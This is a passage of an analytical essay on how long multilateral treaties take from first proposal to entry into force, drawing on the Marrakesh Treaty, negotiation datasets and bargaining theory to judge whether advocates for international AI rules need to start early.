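# How long international rules on technology take, and whether advocates should push for them early

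## When does an international rule begin, and when is it in place?

International rules on technology are agreements between states about how people may develop, sell or use a technology. Some are legally binding, such as the treaties on nuclear weapons and on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Others are declarations or codes of conduct that governments endorse but that are not binding. States have negotiated a few of these agreements in months, but others took years or decades, and some talks have never produced an agreement.

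How long such rules take has become a practical question because of artificial intelligence (AI). A common argument runs like this:

1. Effective international rules on a technology take decades.
2. AI may need such rules within years.
3. So people who want rules must start pushing for them now, or else give up on treaties and look for something faster.

History gives the first premise some support. Armies first used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915. A ban on their use followed in 1925, but the comprehensive Chemical Weapons Convention came only in 1993. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, points out that the chemical and nuclear treaties both came after the weapons' first use, so governments could learn from that use. The AI company Anthropic has also written that arms-control regimes took decades, and warned, "We don't have that long." Goldstein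 (2026) endorses this warning in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

The second premise is a disputed forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a milder version, that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. *The Tragedy of Productivity* goes further and assumes that governance of the most transformative systems would have to be in place before anyone deploys them.

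People who accept both premises draw different conclusions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for starting early, because treaties can take years to negotiate and even very advanced AI might not speed that up much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a draft agreement now but concedes that states will not put it into effect right away. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that an AI treaty is achievable, because the United States has little interest in one when it could make most of the changes it might want through its own institutions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends quicker, non-binding arrangements as an interim step toward treaties.

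We can't draw any of these conclusions until we define the start and end points for the claim that rules "take decades" and say what "early" is compared with.

### The stages of a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement that is binding under international law on the states that join it, whatever it is called. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that conventions, charters, protocols and agreements all follow basically the same legal rules, and that even a "declaration" can be binding, as the 1984 British-Chinese declaration on Hong Kong was.

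Soft law means international principles, declarations or codes that states endorse but are not legally bound to follow. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) includes voluntary resolutions, recommendations, codes of conduct and standards in the category. Most international instruments on AI are soft law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews the main ones and finds only one treaty, the framework convention on AI and human rights that the Council of Europe, a European human-rights organisation, opened for signature in September 2024.

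A rule usually starts with a public call by a scientist, an official or a campaign group for states to agree on something, but no government has to answer. The proposal reaches an official agenda when a body of states agrees to discuss it, and the discussion can go on for years without producing a text. A negotiating mandate is the formal decision by states to start bargaining over the text of an agreement. Delegates sometimes bargain over drafts well before they have a mandate, so counting from the mandate can make the negotiation look shorter than it was.

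Negotiators adopt a treaty when they settle its final text. According to the United Nations' handbook for treaty drafters, *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), all the participating states may agree by consensus, or a conference may vote, which by default requires a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting. Under a consensus rule, any participating state can block a decision.

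States next sign the treaty. If the treaty requires ratification, a state that signs shows it is willing to continue and must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it has not yet accepted the treaty's obligations. It formally consents to them by ratifying, usually after approval at home. The time between signing and ratifying lets governments win that approval and pass the necessary laws. A state that never signed can generally accede later, with the same legal effect as ratifying.

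Entry into force is the date when a treaty begins to bind the states that have ratified it, and only those states. The negotiators choose the condition, commonly a fixed number of ratifications. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five, including at least three from the organisation's members. Some agreements also specify which states must take part. Under its 1989 terms of reference, the International Copper Study Group could start definitively only once states accounting for at least 80 percent of the copper trade had accepted.

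With a simple count, a treaty can be in force while the states that own most of the technology stay outside it, a problem the copper clause deals with. The date those states join then matters more than the date of entry into force. Parties may also have to wait for working verification, the means of checking that others keep the agreement. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty against AI systems far more capable than people, compares this problem to the one faced under START, the treaties in which Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals. Neither side wanted to take the other at its word, and an agreement about data centres would raise the same difficulty.

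Soft law skips ratification and entry into force, but it still has to get onto an agenda, and states still have to negotiate the wording. The time it saves therefore depends on how long the skipped steps would have taken.

States can also divide the work between two treaties. A framework convention sets aims and procedures, and a protocol is a later treaty under it that adds specific duties. The United Nations guide uses the example of the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and its 1987 Montreal Protocol. According to the guide, such protocols make treaty-making simpler and faster. Anyone timing the process can then use either the convention or the protocol as the end point.

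### One treaty, several durations

The Marrakesh Treaty shows how much the choice of dates can change the answer. States negotiated it at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. It lets organisations make copies of published works in Braille, large print or audio for people who cannot read ordinary print, and send those copies across borders, without asking the copyright owner. Before the treaty, national copyright exceptions for blind readers applied only within each country. The Spanish organisation for the blind had more than 100,000 accessible titles but could not share them with Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, according to WIPO's *Landmark treaty opens doors for the visually impaired* (2013).

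The idea of a treaty was much older than the negotiation. In 1985 two international copyright committees published a report by Wanda Noel, a Canadian lawyer, who recommended "an entirely new international instrument" to solve the problem. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a campaign group that supported the treaty, reproduces the passage in *Wanda Noel's 1985 Report on Problems Experienced by the Handicapped*. KEI's history of the proposal lists no further step towards a treaty until November 2008, when the World Blind Union presented a draft text. Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay formally put that draft before WIPO's copyright committee in May 2009. WIPO's account begins in 2004, when its members started to explore whether to harmonise copyright exceptions in general.

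The supporters expected to move faster than they did. Brazil, Ecuador, Mexico and Paraguay planned on a negotiating mandate in September 2010 and adoption in spring 2012, according to a timetable that WIPO (2010) circulated. The mandate came more than two years late, on 18 December 2012, when WIPO's members voted to hold a conference to "negotiate and adopt a treaty" (WIPO, 2012). The treaty then took another six months. Delegates had already done much of the bargaining and arrived in Marrakesh with a draft and a short list of disputes. The intellectual property news service IP-Watch (2013) reported agreement after ten days of hard negotiation.

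WIPO dates the adoption of the Marrakesh Treaty to 27 June 2013. Canada became the twentieth state to join on 30 June 2016, and the treaty entered into force three months later, on 30 September.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noel's proposal, 1985 | Entry into force, September 2016 | 31 years |
| Draft text, November 2008 | Entry into force, September 2016 | 8 years |
| Draft text, November 2008 | Adoption, June 2013 | 5 years |
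| Adoption, June 2013 | Entry into force, September 2016 | 3 years |
| Negotiating mandate, December 2012 | Adoption, June 2013 | 6 months |

Even the longest of these may end too soon. The European Union joined only in October 2018, raising the number of countries covered from 42 to 70 (IP-Watch, 2018). The United States followed in February 2019. It held the largest stock of accessible books in English, and WIPO expected some 550,000 texts to become available to readers in other member countries once the treaty took effect there three months later. That was probably the date that mattered to a blind reader of English in India, which had ratified in 2014. Yet WIPO's director general called Marrakesh the organisation's fastest-growing treaty, and it was, if measured by how quickly states joined after adoption.

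The talks also included a small version of the argument about AI. In 2010 the United States wanted the committee to put the treaty aside and work on a non-binding recommendation, arguing that treaties take a very long time to negotiate, ratify and implement. Supporters of the treaty answered that a recommendation might take almost as long to negotiate and achieve less. KEI backed them with a list of earlier agreements, most of which had taken under four years, but it counted only the time spent negotiating the text, while the American objection also covered ratification and implementation. The European Union made its own non-binding proposal, and the World Blind Union (2010) reported that neither plan won approval from the many disabled people's organisations at WIPO. As late as December 2012, according to KEI (2012), the American delegation was still trying to downgrade the text to something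 of ambiguous, non-treaty status.

On these dates, soft law would have saved the three years between adoption and entry into force. It might also have saved some of the earlier years if reluctant governments had conceded more in a non-binding text, but the record can't show whether they would have. Most of the 31 years passed before there was a draft.

The longest figure, 31 years, counts from the first public call for the treaty, a method that makes a treaty look slower the earlier somebody proposed it. If Noel had written the same report in 2005, the count would have been eleven years, even if the negotiators had done everything the same. A long interval therefore cannot show, by itself, that advocates need to start decades ahead. The early call may have helped bring about the treaty, or it may have had no effect until other people took up the problem.

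A better measure for the AI argument is lead time, the years between the first serious work on a rule and the day it constrains the actors that matter. Measuring it still takes judgement. If serious work on Marrakesh began with the 2008 draft and the United States was the member that mattered most, the lead time was about ten and a half years. It was 34 years if Noel's report counts as serious work.

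Early advocacy is public pressure for rules before the harm is evident, or before most governments think rules are needed. Noel was early only in the second sense, because blind readers were already going without books. Many people now calling for rules on AI are trying to act before the worst harms happen, so the Marrakesh Treaty offers little evidence about their efforts.

### Why not always start early?

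A rule can come too soon as well as too late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. In the early stages, when people can control a technology, they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

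*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why a technology is hard to regulate both early and late. A young technology is still changing, and many of its effects show only after people have deployed it widely and adjusted their habits and institutions to it. By then, some groups have an interest in keeping it. Waiting tends to improve knowledge of the harms but make control harder, so neither waiting nor acting at once is the obvious policy.

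AI regulation already offers an example of the drawback of setting rules early. Some current rules use the amount of computing power that went into training a model to decide its developer's duties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this may work less well than before, because developers can now make a model more capable by using more computing power after training, when the model runs. A regulator who had waited might have picked a better measure, but would have had no rule in the meantime.

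Treaties make the dilemma worse because adoption fixes the text, and unless the treaty provides otherwise, amending it requires the consent of all the parties. Negotiators finished writing the Marrakesh treaty in 2013, and its rules reached the largest English-language collection in 2019. Those six years did little to make the rules outdated, since they concerned Braille and audiobooks. A treaty on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, would have to describe systems that did not exist when negotiators finished writing it.

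The dilemma is only a tendency, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that experience has refuted its extreme form. Regulators have done fairly well where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with many air pollutants, and where designers could build precaution into equipment and routines, as in civil aviation. They have had more trouble with technological capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and hard to define, which fairly describes general-purpose AI. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think the problem hopeless either. The remedies that Genus and Stirling list from his work include keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that people can later correct, and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched.

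Advocates who want to start early can ask for a framework convention, which lets states set up procedures first and leave the specific duties to a protocol once they know more. This is the closest that treaty-making comes to a decision that can be corrected later. A bolder request is a pre-emptive rule, which states agree on before the technology it covers is in general use. This requires the drafters to guess correctly about the technology they are regulating.

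## How long have multilateral agreements taken?

Figures on how long treaties take cover either the negotiation of the text or the wait between adoption and entry into force. They leave out the years before talks begin, which made up most of the wait for the Marrakesh Treaty. Most of the figures also come only from treaties that states completed, so they make the process look faster and more reliable than it is.

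### Bargaining over the text

During the Marrakesh dispute, KEI drew up a list of earlier agreements that gives durations for 16 sets of talks, nearly all about intellectual property. Two took less than a year, seven took one to two years, four took two to three years and three took three to four. The median is between one and two years.

This may be too low. KEI acknowledged that it included only successful negotiations. Five of the 16 agreements were not treaties, but instruments such as a model law and a declaration. The estimates also depend on the starting date. KEI timed the Patent Law Treaty from 1998, when WIPO set up the committee that negotiated it, and got about two years. But WIPO had first proposed a patent treaty in 1983, and experts had worked on a more ambitious version from 1984 until it stalled in 1990. Counting from the first proposal gives 17 years. KEI also seems to have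 miscalculated the time for TRIPS, the world trade agreement on intellectual property. It put the bargaining at three and a half years, but the dates it gives, April 1989 and December 1993, are four years and eight months apart.

Academic researchers took up this question late. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, wrote that systematic evidence was seriously lacking. They introduced a dataset of 170 agreements in several fields, with details of how long the talks lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, used data on 168 agreements to test what makes talks longer. When an international organisation made the first proposal, talks were longer on security agreements but shorter on other subjects.

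A later study, *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), used a random sample of agreements from different fields. Those with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that were due to expire or were otherwise short-term. This is only a correlation, and states may choose temporary agreements for subjects that are easier to settle. If the short duration itself speeds up talks, negotiators who want a quick agreement can offer a temporary one, but they will have to renew it later.

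Trade negotiations are easier to date, because governments usually announce when they start. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, searched news archives for 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. On average, 28 months passed between the announcement of talks and the announcement of a deal, though the time varied widely. Talks took longer when more countries took part.

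Worldwide trade rounds show the same pattern on a larger scale. In 1947, 23 participants needed six months to finish the first round. The Tokyo Round of the 1970s had 102 participants and took 74 months, and the Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months. The Doha Round, which had 153 members when Moser and Rose wrote, began in November 2001 and has never been concluded. Moser and Rose recognised that eight completed rounds were too few to separate the effect of the number of participants from everything else that changed over those decades, so they turned to regional agreements.

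### From adoption to entry into force

KEI's second table shows how long 50 agreements took to enter into force after they were adopted. The 29 on intellectual property took 4.13 years on average, with a median of 3.56. The other 21, on subjects from outer space to tobacco, took 3.42 years on average, with a median of 1.86. They were faster even though they needed more ratifications, 22 on average compared with 8.

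The second mean is higher than its median because a few treaties are listed as very slow, one of them by mistake. KEI's table gives March 2009 as the date the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines entered into force, more than eleven years after it was agreed, but the correct date is March 1999, after about a year and a half. Correcting this date lowers the mean for the 21 agreements from 3.42 to 2.89 years and the median only from 1.86 to 1.81, so the median is the safer figure for data like these. The table also gives 2001 as the agreement date for the Patent Cooperation Treaty, with entry into force six months later, although KEI's own list of negotiations has states adopting it in 1970.

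Two of the slow cases are genuine. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights took nine years to enter into force, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties took almost eleven, even though it was fairly technical and 79 states had voted for it with only one against. Gamble (1980), in *Post World War II Multilateral Treaty-Making*, noted that only 47 of those 79 states signed the Vienna Convention, and that after ten years it was still two ratifications short of the 35 it needed.

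Gamble also looked at the four conventions on the law of the sea that states signed in Geneva in 1958. The conventions took more than six years on average to enter into force. Even the convention on the high seas, the least controversial of the four, took 13 years to reach 50 parties. Among the maritime treaties Gamble compared, the more important ones generally took longer to get the ratifications they required.

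In *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, Korula (1992) studied 61 environmental treaties, adopted after 1972 and in force by 1992, and 31 European parties, including the European Community. For each party, Korula calculated the average number of years from a treaty's adoption until it took effect there, across all the treaties that party had accepted. The overall average was 4.16 years, and national averages ranged from 3 years in San Marino to about 6.5 in Malta.

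Democracies and the communist states of eastern Europe did not differ significantly in speed, though Korula had expected them to. The five Nordic countries were faster than the rest, at about 3.5 years compared with 4.3. The subject of the treaty mattered more. Treaties on air pollution and the ozone layer took 2.5 years on average, compared with 5.2 for those on river and marine pollution. An earlier study by Bertram Spector, which Korula cites, found a longer average of 5.8 years for 33 international environmental agreements over seven decades.

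| Source | What it measured | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEI | Bargaining over the text | 16 completed talks | Median between 1 and 2 years |
| Moser and Rose | Announcement of talks to deal | 88 regional trade agreements | Mean 2.3 years |
| KEI | Adoption to entry into force | 29 intellectual-property agreements | Mean 4.1 years, median 3.6 |
| KEI | Adoption to entry into force | 21 other agreements, with the landmine date corrected | Mean 2.9 years, median 1.8 |
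| Korula | Adoption to taking effect in each country | 61 environmental treaties in Europe | Mean 4.2 years |

### The negotiations that are missing

Every row of this table leaves out some of the slowest cases, partly because researchers usually start from a list of agreements and work backwards, which excludes talks that failed.

*Choosing not to conclude* (Konken, 2021) covers attempts by the United States and Canada between 1980 and 2020 to negotiate preferential trade agreements, including attempts that failed. In these agreements, the partners give each other better terms than they give other countries. The paper counts an attempt once the governments had announced it and held at least one formal round of talks. Konken classed it as a failure if the governments had not met for 18 months and had no recorded plan to meet within the next 12.

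Of the 68 attempts, 35 succeeded, 31 failed and two were still going. The failures lasted 36.6 months on average, compared with 21.8 months for the other 37. Canada's talks with four Central American countries, for example, lasted 113 months and 12 formal rounds before Canada ended them. Studying only the signed agreements would leave out almost half of the attempts, including the failures, which took longer on average.

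The failed talks also involved more parties, about ten on average compared with three, so some of the extra time probably reflects the size of the group. The 46 percent failure rate applies to trade deals, most of them between two sides, so it isn't a sound estimate for a global treaty on a dangerous technology, whose chances could be better or much worse.

Even Konken's data begin only when governments start to talk. Konken notes that the full set of proposals that officials never explored is unknowable. Wanda Noel's 1985 proposal would have counted as one of these for more than twenty years. This gap is serious for advocates because much of their work happens before governments start to talk, and no failure rate exists for that stage.

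The other problem is that some talks are still unfinished when the researcher stops counting. Suppose states start work on five treaties. Three take 2, 3 and 4 years, and the other two are still unfinished after 13 and 20 years. If we drop the unfinished ones, the mean is 3 years, but this ignores the fact that they will take more than 13 and more than 20 years. The median of all five is 4 years however long the unfinished ones take, because both have already lasted longer than that. The mean of all five is unknown. It would be 8.4 years if both unfinished talks ended today, so it must be at least that, and if one of them never ends, there is no mean to calculate.

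Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods, can include unfinished negotiations by treating the time they have taken so far as a minimum. Moser and Rose used one of these methods, but their sample contained only signed agreements, so there were no unfinished negotiations to include.

Including a single unfinished negotiation can greatly raise the mean. The eight completed trade rounds took a mean of 32 months and a median of 19. The Doha Round is still unfinished after 25 years, and counting it at that length raises the mean to 62 months but the median only to 22.

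Studies of entry into force also left out treaties that were still waiting. Korula excluded the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, because it was not yet in force in June 1992. It entered into force in November 1994, after almost 12 years, nearly three times Korula's average. Gamble had correctly expected a long wait, but had also predicted in 1980 that the treaty would probably never enter into force. KEI's averages leave out a convention on choice-of-court agreements, adopted in 2005, because it had not yet taken effect. It did so in 2015.

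Adding the Law of the Sea convention to Korula's 61 treaties would have changed the average by only about six weeks. Its omission matters more because it makes the sample less representative of ambitious treaties. The convention was probably the most ambitious treaty on the environment or the oceans in those two decades, and anyone who wants to know how long such treaties take would look at it first.

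However, unfinished talks can still produce an agreement. Canada and the European Free Trade Association, a group of European countries outside the European Union, launched trade talks in 1998 and paused them for six years over issues such as access to Canada's shipbuilding market. They reached an agreement in 2007. Under Konken's rule, those talks would have counted as a failure in 2004.

### Has treaty-making stagnated?

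These averages come mostly from the twentieth century, and several international lawyers argue that states have since become much worse at making treaties. If they are right, an agreement started now will probably take longer than these averages.

The best-known count of new multilateral treaties is in *When Structures Become Shackles* (Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters, 2014). It covers treaties deposited with the United Nations Secretary-General, the official keeper of many multilateral treaties. There were between 34 and 37 new ones in every decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, but only 20 from 2000 to 2010 and none in the next three years. Protocols and amendments also became rarer. The national treaty records of the United States, France, the Netherlands and Belgium show declines too.

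The last part of that count is too low. States adopted the Arms Trade Treaty and the Minamata Convention on mercury in 2013, and the Secretary-General is the depositary of both. But two treaties in three years would still be well below the old rate.

*An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making* (Kravik, 2021) greatly overstates the fall. Kravik, who worked at Norway's foreign ministry, wrote that states had deposited fewer than two new treaties a year since 2000, compared with at least 34 "in any year" of the previous five decades. But 34 is the minimum per decade, not per year. The earlier rate was about three and a half treaties a year, so the number fell by roughly half, not the 95 percent that Kravik's figures imply.

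A fall in the number of treaties could mean that states are trying less often, failing more often or taking longer, or that they need fewer new treaties because they already have so many. The count alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Kravik's main contribution was to examine the many attempts to reach agreements. States have been trying to agree on a comprehensive convention on terrorism since 2000, but still disagree about whether it should cover armed groups in wartime. In 2008, Russia and China proposed a treaty against weapons in space, which the United States has opposed ever since. From 2012 to 2015, Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross consulted governments about rules on detention in civil wars and on compliance with the laws of war. States would not agree to negotiate binding rules, and they dropped the effort in 2018. Kravik blames these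 failures mainly on rivalry between the great powers.

States have kept producing treaties on the law of the sea, so the decline is not the same everywhere. For example, a review conference recommended binding rules on illegal fishing in 2006, and states adopted an agreement by consensus three years later. Because Kravik picked fields where the law had obvious gaps, the article is good evidence that many attempts fail, but it can't be used to estimate what share of them do.

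*Treaty Stasis* (2017), an essay by a lawyer who works on international agreements, suggests more optimistically that states may turn to bilateral deals and non-binding arrangements when a field already has a working framework and they no longer need another large treaty. That could explain part of the decline, but it does not fit very well with the failures Kravik describes, because in those cases many governments wanted a treaty and others blocked it.

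The United States also joined fewer multilateral treaties after the 1990s. *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice* (Buys, 2014) found that the country became a party to a record 105 in the 1990s and to 62 in the following decade. Some of the drop may have been a return to normal after the unusual period just following the Cold War, but 62 was the lowest figure since the 1960s.

The slowdown continued into the 2010s in the subjects covered by the first ten chapters of the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General* (2026), which include diplomatic relations, human rights, drugs, health and trade. Those chapters contain seven new treaties from the 1990s, six from the 2000s and two from the 2010s, not counting protocols and amendments.

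States have been more active in other fields, adopting the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2015, a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, a treaty on biodiversity in the high seas in 2023 and a convention on cybercrime in 2024. States approved the mandate to negotiate the cybercrime convention in 2019 by only 79 votes to 60, and Kravik thought it highly unlikely that many states outside the majority would take part. But five years later, the General Assembly adopted the text without a vote.

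Stagnation is therefore a fair description of the number of new treaties, at least until the early 2010s. There is much less evidence that states now take longer to complete a treaty than they used to. Several of the newer treaties also lack the states that matter most, so measured by lead time they are still unfinished. All the nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks on the nuclear ban, and the main producers and users of cluster munitions, with about 90 percent of the world's stockpile, did not help negotiate the 2008 treaty that bans them.

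### Does it take decades?

States usually settled the text of the treaties in these datasets within four years of starting negotiations, and the treaties entered into force about two to four years after that. Together, the two stages suggest a total of about three to eight years, though this estimate is rough because the figures come from different samples. The Marrakesh Treaty took eight years from first draft to entry into force, at the slow end of that range.

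"Decades" better describes the whole path if it includes early official work or failed attempts. The high-seas treaty, for example, took about 21 years from the first working group to entry into force. The General Assembly set up that group in 2004 to look for gaps in existing law. Eleven years later, in 2015, states decided to develop a binding treaty. They adopted it in June 2023, and it entered into force in January 2026. When Kravik wrote in 2021, the treaty was still unfinished, so a table of completed treaties would have left it out.

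The claim is also true of some efforts that have produced no agreement. The terrorism convention has been under discussion for 26 years, and the treaty on weapons in space was proposed 18 years ago.

People who want a treaty on AI therefore shouldn't plan on it taking the average time, because it could be faster or slower. If the major powers were ready to bargain, past agreements give no reason to think the treaty would take decades. Until then, the time already spent on it would be a poor guide to how much longer it would take, and nobody has good data on how many proposals never reach the bargaining stage.

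## Why do negotiations and ratification take so long?

Some causes of delay keep governments from bargaining seriously at all, while others slow the bargaining or hold up approval at home after negotiators have agreed. The causes overlap, and studies of completed treaties mostly capture those that take effect later in the process.

### Holding out for better terms

States could write almost any treaty in several ways that would each leave all of them better off than no treaty, but they would disagree about which was best. Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states have to settle this disagreement before they can cooperate on nearly anything, including arms, trade and pollution.

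Many scholars had thought that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other later for cheating. Fearon agreed that this makes a treaty easier to enforce. But the terms of a lasting deal matter more, so each side has more reason to hold out for the version it prefers.

A simple version of the model has two states and two possible deals. Each deal favours one side, which gets benefits worth H a year, while the other gets only L. Until one side accepts the deal that favours the other, neither gets any benefit and each loses c a year, for example from an arms race or a trade war. Both states discount the future at a rate r a year, so a benefit of 1 a year for ever is worth 1/r today.

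Suppose one state is deciding whether to give in now or wait a little longer. Waiting for a short time dt costs it (L + c)dt, which is the benefit it could already have had from the worse deal plus the cost of the standoff. But the other side may give in during that time, and the waiting state would then get H instead of L from then on, a gain worth (H − L)/r today. If the other side concedes at a yearly rate of λ, the chance that it does so in that short time is λdt. In the equilibrium that Fearon studied, neither side gains by changing its plan, so the expected gain from waiting must equal the cost:

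λ(H − L)/r = L + c, and therefore λ = r(L + c)/(H − L)

The standoff ends when either side concedes. If the two sides are alike, each concedes at rate λ, so the combined rate is 2λ and the expected delay is 1/(2λ) years. This matches Fearon's general formula, in which the sides can differ and each side's rate of conceding depends on the other side's L and c.

The numbers in this table are invented.

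| Case | r | L | H | c | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.05 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 10 years |
| A crisis makes waiting costly | 0.05 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 years |
| The two deals are closer together | 0.05 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 years |
| States care more about the future | 0.025 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 20 years |

In the starting case, each side concedes at a rate of 5 percent a year, so the combined rate is 10 percent and the expected delay is 10 years. The crisis doubles both rates, which cuts the expected delay to 5 years.

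Long delays are not inevitable in this model. In one of Fearon's examples, the states have a 63 percent chance of agreeing within a year if each side loses five times as much per year of standoff as the difference between the two deals, and the discount rate is 10 percent. The model also has equilibria in which one side gives in at once.

The model's biggest simplification is allowing only two deals, when real negotiators can usually compromise between them. If the sides can propose any compromise and know each other's preferences, standard bargaining models usually predict immediate agreement. Delay can return when the sides are unsure how much waiting would hurt one another, because a state that would lose little by waiting may have to hold out to convince the others of that.

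Fearon offered some rough evidence for the theory. Territorial disputes, where any settlement is expected to last for generations, often go on for decades, as the dispute between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands has. Governments that want to steady a currency for a few months usually agree quickly. Treaties with no end date also take longer to negotiate, which fits the theory.

The model is discouraging for people who want early rules on a technology, because it implies that early talks could be slow even if every government wanted an agreement. Before the harm is evident, governments lose little by waiting, so c is low. They may also expect the rules to shape an important industry for decades, which makes the terms worth fighting over.

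A deadline can help if negotiators believe it will hold. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, they made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American president's congressional authority to make a deal expired. In the Uruguay Round, similar deadlines passed without agreement, and Congress extended the authority.

### More parties, and a veto for each

When many states negotiate, one that holds out risks the others making a deal without it. Fearon points out that this risk works like a higher discount rate and gives the state a reason to settle. During the talks on the Single European Act in the 1980s, for example, France and Germany could credibly threaten to form their own free trade area when negotiations with Britain stalled.

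A consensus rule removes the threat of being left out, at least inside the forum where it applies. Waiting is therefore safer for each state, and a state that prefers no agreement can block one by refusing. The others can still negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s, but the states that matter most may not join the resulting treaty.

The number of parties also matters. In Moser and Rose's trade data, doubling the number of partners cut the chance that talks would finish at any given time by about 36 percent. That chance was about half as high for talks across regions as for talks within one region. Evidence from other fields is weaker. Simonelli also tested the number of parties, but the paper's abstract does not mention an effect.

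Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, tested whether trade talks take longer when governments start further apart. They studied 198 negotiations after 1990, using the agreements each country had already signed as a measure of what it would want in the next one. Differences between these earlier agreements did not predict how long talks lasted, but countries whose agreements differed more were less likely to start talks at all. This is another reason why data on negotiations understate the difficulty of getting an agreement.

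### Uncertain science and unverifiable promises

Governments that don't know how much damage a technology will do can't tell how much a treaty is worth to them. Those the treaty would burden most have a reason to stress the doubts, and the others can't easily prove them wrong. Fearon lists scientific disagreement and the complexity of the subject among the ordinary causes of delay. Growing scientific agreement can also get talks started, as Fearon says it did for the 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution.

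States may not bargain seriously if they expect that they could not detect cheating, because they have no reason to fight over the terms of a deal that nobody would keep. Fearon expected such states to discuss how to make checking possible, sign something vague, or not negotiate. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and American officials used arms talks largely to win over public opinion. Serious bargaining began in 1963, over a ban on nuclear tests in places where each side could detect them without inspectors.

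Researchers who study only serious negotiations will find that verification was rarely the main obstacle, because in many cases the states had to solve it before they would negotiate.

### Approval at home

Delays in ratification sometimes have nothing to do with a treaty's merits. In a 1971 study of 81 United Nations treaties, which Korula reviews, Schachter and colleagues found that governments often had no objection to treaties they had not accepted. Some lacked the staff to translate a treaty or draft the necessary laws. Japan took six years to ratify the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because its parliament was busy with an election law and a bribery scandal.

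Opponents can also use the delay to organise. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty. Korula cites a calculation from about 1990 that the senators from the 17 smallest states, with 7.1 percent of the population, could block a treaty.

The opposition often comes from industry. Bertram Spector found that environmental treaties took longer to ratify when they also dealt with business issues, and suggested that business coalitions were the reason. In Korula's own data, however, treaties that restricted commerce and industry took an average of 4.13 years to take effect in a country, almost the same as the average for all treaties. But if industry kept a country out of a treaty altogether, or weakened the text beforehand, its influence would not have shown up as a delay.

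Public pressure doesn't always speed treaties up either. In the European countries for which Korula had opinion polls, treaties took effect sooner where more people were very concerned about climate change, but later where more were very concerned about local drinking water. There were only about 15 cases, so neither correlation is strong evidence.

Studies of trade talks disagree about how democracy affects their length. Lechner and Wüthrich found that democracies finished faster than autocracies, perhaps because leaders wanted results before an election. This advantage disappeared when a deal required new commitments in about a fifth or more of the areas covered by a country's usual agreements. Services, investment, intellectual property and standards caused the most difficulty. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* links domestic checks on a government's power to longer talks, and finds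 that agreements reaching further into domestic policy took longer to negotiate and to ratify. Both studies suggest that an agreement requiring major new domestic laws will be slow, and a serious AI treaty probably would be too.

States have found ways around ratification. They can apply a treaty provisionally, as they did with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) for more than forty years. They can also put technical standards in an annex and let an international body update them without a new round of ratification. Korula notes the objection that this weakens democratic control over the rules.

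Finally, a treaty must meet its own conditions for entry into force. In an undergraduate paper, *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, Diallo (2014) examined 74 treaties and argued that states set demanding conditions where they fear that others will benefit without contributing. Only one of the 21 human-rights treaties in the sample required particular states or groups of states to join before taking effect. A demanding condition protects the first states to ratify from carrying the burden alone, but it can also let a few states block the treaty. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires 44 named states to ratify it and is still not in force.

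### The climate agreements

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess the science, and have since adopted three main climate agreements. The table compares these agreements with the 2023 treaty on biodiversity in the high seas.

| Agreement | Mandate | Adoption | Entry into force | Mandate to adoption | Adoption to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate convention | December 1990 | May 1992 | March 1994 | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
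| Kyoto Protocol | April 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 2.7 years | 7.2 years |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | December 2015 | November 2016 | 4.0 years | 0.9 years |
| High seas treaty | June 2015 | June 2023 | January 2026 | 8.0 years | 2.6 years |

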